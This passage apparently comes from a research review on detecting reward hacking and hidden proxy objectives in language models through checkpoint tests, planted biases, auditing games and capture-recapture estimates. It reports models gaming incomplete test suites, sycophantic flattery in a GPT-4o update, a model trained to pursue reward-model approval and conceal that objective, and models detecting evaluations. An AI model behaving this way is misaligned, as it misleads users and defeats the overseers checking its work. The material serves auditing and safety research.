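A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved partway through training. An investigator who tested all six runs at step 100 would find hacking in only two of them, although in every run the model eventually exploited a bias in the reward. Finding no hacking at one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the same reward will not produce it later.

Testing only the final model may reveal the feature, but not when it appeared or what else changed at the time. In one exploratory trial, an LLM agent that mainly compared the first and last checkpoints found the planted words, but put the start of hacking at step 631, the last checkpoint, instead of step 116. Wang, Hao and colleagues also tried a monitor that judged 16 checkpoints one at a time, and it raised no alarm in three of the six runs. Agents that could compare checkpoints and calculate how common a feature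 was at each one detected hacking in all six.

Testing 20 proxies at ten checkpoints makes 200 tests. The permutation test can account for all of them if the investigator uses the smallest p-value across all proxies and checkpoints as the test statistic, and keeps each question's errors from all ten checkpoints together when shuffling.

These experiments used one small model and one planted bias at a time. Real rewards may contain several related biases, which would make the timing and the cause harder to identify.

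### Test-passing before it becomes visible

Since hacking can begin late, an earlier warning sign would be useful. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for one in models learning to write code. The training reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite with three known loopholes, one of which was to return an object that tests as equal to anything. A complete test suite, not used in training, showed whether programs worked. The researchers counted a program as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the training tests but less than 10% of the tests in the complete suite.

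At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of programs and measured three abilities:

- judging whether a program really solves the task
- predicting whether the training tests will accept it
- explaining how it exploits a gap in the tests.

They measured these abilities in three ways: reading the reasoning the model wrote while solving problems, asking it direct questions about the programs, and looking for matching patterns in its internal activations. Their main score, which comes from the direct questions, is the share of known hacks for which the model clearly showed all three abilities.

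In their main model, which had 14 billion parameters, the abilities emerged in the order listed, at about steps 27, 47 and 103. The combined score passed 0.35 at about step 124, and the hack rate reached a sustained 25% at about step 164. The researchers chose the 0.35 threshold to describe the pattern, so the exact gap between these two events matters less than their order, which was the same at nearby thresholds.

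The score added information beyond the hack rate. Checkpoints with a hack rate below 5% but a high score averaged 37% within 20 steps. Checkpoints already hacking 15–30% of the time but with a low score averaged only 25%. An error-pattern test on the first group would have had few hacks to analyse.

Beigi and colleagues also varied the proxy during training by closing two of the three loopholes at step 180. As training continued, hacking moved to whichever loophole remained open, which accounted for 85–91% of hacks. Proxy pursuit predicts this shift, whereas there would be no reason for ordinary programming errors to match the one remaining loophole.

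When they instead switched to a reward based on the complete tests, the hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, while the score barely changed. After 80 steps they restored the faulty reward, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

This result also shows why the score can't be used as a diagnosis. During honest training, the model could still explain the loopholes but almost never used them. Any capable programmer might be able to explain them too. A high score shows that a model knows how to exploit the tests, but the only way to find out whether it will is to observe what it does.

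### Limits on testing frontier models

Outside investigators can run the permutation test and the coin-flip experiment on a commercial model, because both require only prompts and answers. Tracing a proxy back to the reward requires much more access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders can often only query the model, at the developer's discretion, and that their access to training data and model internals is highly limited. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that outsiders should be able to examine intermediate checkpoints, reward models and training responses, but acknowledges that these are among the most sensitive intellectual property in the world.

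Outside evaluators sometimes get broader access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Apollo Research suggests that developers could start by running outsiders' tests on their own checkpoints and returning the results, so they would not have to share any training data.

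The most direct way to show that a reward caused a behaviour is to retrain the model without the suspected bias and see whether the behaviour disappears. This takes a lot of computation even for small models. The experiments with planted biases took about 2,000 hours on H100s, which are high-end AI chips, and the researchers say limited computing power kept them mainly to a 4-billion-parameter model. Retraining a frontier model to test one proxy would take far more computation, and few developers are likely to do it for each proxy on a list.

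Models may also behave differently if they detect a test. Apollo Research reported in March 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often detected when it was in an alignment evaluation. This could affect the coin-flip experiment, because a long series of users who confidently endorse wrong answers doesn't look much like ordinary use. If the model's errors stop following the users' opinions, it may not be pursuing approval, or it may have detected the test. Investigators can reduce this risk by taking real user prompts and changing only the opinion in them.

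## Can a proxy that nobody listed be missed?

A proxy that nobody listed can be missed even when investigators correct for multiple testing. The correction limits false claims about the candidates they tested, but it can't reveal a feature they didn't test, however much that feature raises the reward. An investigator could test seven candidates, correctly identify two of them as proxies, and still miss the proxy behind the reward hacking.

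The share of real proxies that a search finds is its *recall*. A search can miss a real proxy for three reasons:

- nobody proposes it
- it hardly varies in the data
- the test has too little power to detect its effect.

The losses at each stage of the search multiply. Suppose a search proposes 60% of the real proxies, 90% of those vary enough to test, and the tests have 80% power. Recall, the share of real proxies detected, is then 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 43%. Collecting enough data for 95% power would raise it only to 51%, whereas proposing 80% of the real proxies would raise it to 58%.

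### Two habits that OpenAI's checks did not cover

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had tested the model on maths, coding, chat and personality, had experts talk to it, and tried it on a small number of users. But none of the evaluations it ran before release tracked sycophancy. The experts did not explicitly flag it either, although some said the model "felt" slightly off.

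Approval was already a known candidate. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the checks before release.

The trial with users was unlikely to reveal that the model agreed with people too much, because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, and people often give good ratings to a model that agrees with them. The update had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial partly measured what the model had learned to maximise. OpenAI released the update because these users liked the model, and later called that the wrong decision.

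In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter account of the update, OpenAI promised to expand its evaluations to catch problems beyond sycophancy. Seven months after the update, it noticed a problem that few people would have listed. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The habit did not show up as a falling evaluation score or a jump in a training metric, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

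Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, so OpenAI was checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the investigators to include both in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the model's launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. The "Nerdy" personality, a style that users could select, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, almost 80 times the rate in other responses. OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained a creature word with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for the outputs with creature words.

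Once somebody had named the feature, a simple comparison was enough to find the reward that encouraged it. But GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and picked up the habit too. Testing only "goblin" and "gremlin" would also have missed "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", which OpenAI later found had become tics as well.

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but creature words increased by almost the same proportion in responses without those instructions. Someone who tested only the rewards for ordinary conversation might have found no preference for goblins, even though the model was mentioning them in those conversations.

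### Too little variation or too little data

If paired responses never differ in some feature, no number of votes will show whether people like it. Movva and colleagues point out that investigators can check for this before paying anyone to vote, by looking at how the responses in each pair differ.

Rare features are almost as hard to test as features that never vary. Suppose one response in 1,000 mentions a goblin. Among 2,500 random pairs, only about five would have a goblin in just one of the two responses. Even if the reward model scored the response with the goblin higher all five times, the p-value would be 0.06, before any correction for multiple testing. A rewriter could create enough pairs by adding a goblin to every response, but somebody would first have to think of testing for goblins.

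The test can also miss a feature that varies in every pair if its effect is too small. After finding that one model favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, Arcuschin and colleagues tested four other models. In the first 200 applications, adding fluent Spanish raised the approval rate by 3.5 to 5.0 percentage points in all four, while French and German made little difference. None of these effects survived the full testing procedure. With 200 applications, a significance threshold of 0.01 and decisions that differ in 20% of cases, the test has 80% power only for effects of at least 10.8 percentage points.

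Researchers do not always report why a proxy is missing. In the main results tables in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, "n.s." can mean either that an attribute had no significant effect on a model or that the LLM never proposed it for that model. More data could help in the first case but not in the second.

### Can a search find planted proxies?

One way to measure recall is to plant a proxy and see whether a search finds it. Wang and colleagues did this for the first step of their search, in which an LLM reads scored responses and proposes features. They altered a reward model's scores to favour one of three features: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headings, or lists. They also added random noise to represent the effects of everything else in the response.

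The LLM often proposed the planted opening even when noise almost hid its effect. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the LLM does not propose only features that separate high-scoring from low-scoring responses, and may also mention whatever stands out in the text. How often the feature appeared also made a large difference, with the LLM most likely to propose it when many responses had it and many did not.

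These results are rough because each condition had only 10 runs. If the LLM proposed a feature in five of the 10 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would be 24% to 76%. Even 10 out of 10 would be compatible with a true rate of 72%. The three planted features are also familiar and easy to see, so the LLM would probably do worse with less familiar ones.

The reward model clearly rewarded triple spaces between words in 11 of the 20 topics, but the search put them on its final list for only one. Wang and colleagues believe they probably did not miss any obvious and pervasive bias. They also say they have probably not found everything, since their search produced candidates in only seven topics.

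Arcuschin and colleagues report that their method detected 34 of 40 planted biases (85%), but their test could not show whether the method would miss a bias that its LLM never thought of. They instructed a model to secretly favour certain loan applicants and to justify its decisions on financial grounds. They planted a bias in each direction for each of 20 attributes, all taken from the list that the method had already generated for the same task.

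The planted biases were also much stronger than natural ones. The researchers instructed the model always to approve one kind of applicant and reject the other, while the biases they found in ordinary models shifted approval rates by about 1.5 to 6 percentage points. All 40 planted biases had statistically significant effects. The six misses came from the filter that removes influences the model mentions in its reasoning, so the 85% mainly measures how well that filter works. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that biases the LLM does not propose "will not be tested", and regard this as a limit of any automated hypothesis generation. They suggest adding candidates from human experts.

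In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested an investigator that had to propose the answer itself. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid admitting it. An LLM agent investigated each model and made 10 guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had another LLM write many passages for the model to continue.

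Those figures don't measure false discoveries, since a successful run could include nine wrong guesses. They also depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in about 85% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but the overall average implies a rate of only about 31% on models that had learned it from example conversations. A proxy learned from a reward is probably closer to the second case, because no document describes it.

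### One general proxy behind 52 specific ones

A list of specific features can also miss a proxy that is more general than any of them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models score highly. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there, and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the errors.

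The model also began to exploit the other five, although this second stage had not rewarded it for doing so. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary for general readers, notes that the 52 behaviours are connected only by the model's belief that reward models favour them.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. To succeed, a team had to trace the behaviour to supposed errors in reward models and identify more than 90% of the 52.

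| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Succeeded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Model weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Queries to the model only | More than 70 | No |

The hours for the successful teams measure the time until they found the documents about reward models, which made up one in 10,000 of the pretraining documents they had received. After that, they could get the full list by reading the documents or asking the model. Team 1 found the documents by looking at which internal features became active when the model processed text about an AI with worrying behaviours. Team 3 had the model continue what looked like private notes about what it should not mention, and the output referred to reward models. The team planned to search the data for that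 phrase, but found the documents slightly sooner by searching for an invented person's name.

Team 4 noticed many odd behaviours but identified fewer than eight of the 52. Without the training data, it could not rule out that somebody had simply trained the model to show each behaviour.

A scan of specific proxies would face the same problem. An investigator who tested for chocolate in recipes would correctly detect that preference and might remove it, but 51 others would remain. The scan would also need suitable prompts, since many of the behaviours appear only in recipes, poems or code.

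Testing the reward could even mislead investigators. One of the five unrewarded behaviours was ending a poem with a stanza about the poem itself. A test would have correctly found that such endings had no effect on the reward, but the model wrote them anyway.

If a model has learned a general proxy rather than a list of specific ones, it should adopt a new behaviour once it learns that reward models favour it. Marks and colleagues tested this by giving the model several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered preference of reward models, such as one for blocks of code. They then asked about a different article. For comparison, they attributed the same kind of preference to others, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. Over training, the model became more likely to adopt a preference attributed to reward models than one attributed to anyone else.

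The game is weak evidence about how much access auditors need. If one of the four teams was going to fail for unrelated reasons, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without the data. That team also consisted of researchers from outside Anthropic. The teams with data had an advantage that real auditors may lack, because the documents stated the answer. But Marks and colleagues had trained the model to hide its objective, which made the task harder for every team.

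Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. This model also exploited five errors that they had left out of the second stage of training. Two unusual ways of prompting had exposed information about reward models in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, but they almost never worked on this one.

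The researchers also found an internal feature that was active on the documents about reward models and during several of the behaviours, such as quoting a country's population, recommending films and encouraging users to vote. This suggests a common mechanism that a list of separate behaviours would not reveal. In the original Llama, however, the same feature responded mostly to technical and scientific text, so auditors might not have recognised its meaning. The researchers did not test this with an auditing game.

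The replication gives less support to the idea that the model will pursue anything it believes reward models favour. When Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the news-article test, the Llama model was only slightly more likely to adopt preferences attributed to reward models, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. In the original model, the difference had grown by 11 percentage points over training.

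### Estimating the gap from overlap

If two searches work independently, the overlap between their results gives a rough estimate of how many proxies both missed. Biologists use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose search A finds 12 proxies and search B finds 10, including six that A also found. B found six of A's 12, so it seems to find about half of all proxies. Its 10 would then be half of the total:

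total ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20.

Together the searches found 16 different proxies, so about four are still missing. Software engineers use the same approach to estimate how many defects an inspection has missed, and *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) cites a review of ten years of research on it.

The estimate is too low when some proxies are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 40 real proxies and two searches. Each search has a 90% chance of finding each of the 10 familiar proxies, but only a 10% chance of finding each of the 30 obscure ones. On average, each search finds 12 proxies and they share 8.4, which gives an estimated total of about 17. Together, the searches have found between 15 and 16 different proxies, so only one or two seem to be missing, when about 24 actually are. This is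 a serious problem when LLMs do the searching, because they have often learned about the same well-known proxies from the same papers.

Other errors push the estimate up. If two of A's 12 proxies and two of B's 10 are false discoveries that the other search did not make, removing them gives 10 × 8 / 6 ≈ 13, which leaves about one missing proxy instead of four. The estimate also rises if the investigator fails to recognise the same proxy under two names. Matching only five of the six shared proxies would raise it from 20 to 24.

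With more than two searches, investigators can use a formula named after the statistician Anne Chao. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, apply it to fragments of prompts that improve a model's performance. If the searches have found S different items, of which f₁ turned up in exactly one search and f₂ in exactly two, the estimated total is

S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)).

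Suppose five searches find 12 proxies, of which five appear in only one search and two appear in exactly two. The estimated total is 12 + (5 × 4)/(2 × 3) ≈ 15, so around three are missing. When many proxies appear only once, further searching would probably find more. Spangher and colleagues call the estimate a lower bound and stress that it covers only what their sampling methods could eventually find.

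Arcuschin and colleagues did five runs on loan decisions. All five found an effect of gender, four found English proficiency, four found a formal tone and two found minority ethnicity, so an average run found three of the four biases. No bias was found in exactly one run, so f₁ is zero and the formula gives an estimate of zero missed biases. But the runs differed only in their random seed. If the LLM that proposed the attributes would never propose the one behind a particular bias, all five runs would miss that bias and the estimate would still be zero.

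A related method, the *Good–Turing estimator*, helps to decide when to stop asking for proposals. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews it in a study of rare facts. The chance that the next proposal will be new is roughly the share of proposals so far that have appeared exactly once. If an LLM makes 400 proposals and 60 appear only once, about 15% of further proposals should be new. The general error guarantee is loose: plus or minus 26 percentage points for 400 independent proposals and 5 points for 10,000. A new proposal may also not be a real proxy.

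Searches that work in different ways are therefore worth combining. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent summaries of conversations from another automated auditor, Petri. The agent's overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%, but it detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. It detected a planted behaviour about animal welfare in only 37 runs instead of 60. If successes with and without the summaries were independent, running both versions would detect the deference about 74% of the time and the animal-welfare behaviour about 97%.

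Movva and colleagues also found more than 1.5 times as many significant preferences as an earlier method based on prompting an LLM. The preferences that method had missed included ones for unsafe responses in data from LMArena, a site where users vote on chatbots' answers.

Combining different searches improves recall but makes capture–recapture harder to interpret. If one search focuses on style and the other on content, they will overlap very little even when each has found almost everything in its own area, so the estimated total will be too high.

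### How much do the listed proxies explain?

Another approach is to measure how well the listed features predict people's choices or a reward model's scores. If they predict poorly, something not on the list must be affecting those choices or scores.

Movva and colleagues measured how well their features predicted human votes using the AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The features reached an average of 0.672 across seven datasets. A reward model trained on the votes could use anything in the text, and it reached 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance.

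Part of the other 33% may come from the intended objective, so the figure doesn't measure hidden proxies. People prefer accurate and relevant answers, and a reward model may detect some of that quality that the embeddings behind the listed features miss. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively right answers, but they kept the ambiguous cases, so this remains possible.

Simplification accounts for more of the gap. The features achieved 84% of the improvement that the embeddings allowed, which implies that the embeddings achieved about 80% of the reward model's. So roughly 20 of the missing 33 percentage points were lost in converting the text to embeddings, and 13 in reducing the embeddings to 32 features, of which only four were active per pair on average. The prediction also added up the features' effects. If lists help in how-to guides and hurt elsewhere, a reward model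 can learn both patterns, but a single average effect for lists cannot express them, so the missing signal would come from one of the 32 features already included.

A small gap doesn't rule out a missed proxy either. Suppose an unlisted proxy appears in 1% of pairs and decides the outcome in all of them. Someone unaware of it would still guess half of those pairs correctly, so adding it to the list would improve overall accuracy by only half a percentage point. Training could still make that proxy common. The analysis can also attribute an unlisted feature's effect to a listed feature that it usually accompanies.

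Raters' own explanations provide a separate check for missed proxies. For 5,000 pairs in one dataset, Movva and colleagues had an LLM compare raters' written reasons with the features active in each pair. At least one of the four active features matched the rater's reason in 60.4% of cases. The match rate was 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features, so some of the agreement is due to loose matching. Reasons that match no feature are a useful source of new candidates, although raters often write very little and may not know why they preferred a response.

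Investigators can also look for reward hacking without naming a proxy, by comparing the reward during training with a separate measure of quality. In the coding experiments by Beigi and colleagues, the complete test suite would have revealed a problem even to someone who hadn't thought of the loopholes. But the separate measure must not share the reward's weakness. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o with users failed as a check partly because it measured whether people liked the answers.
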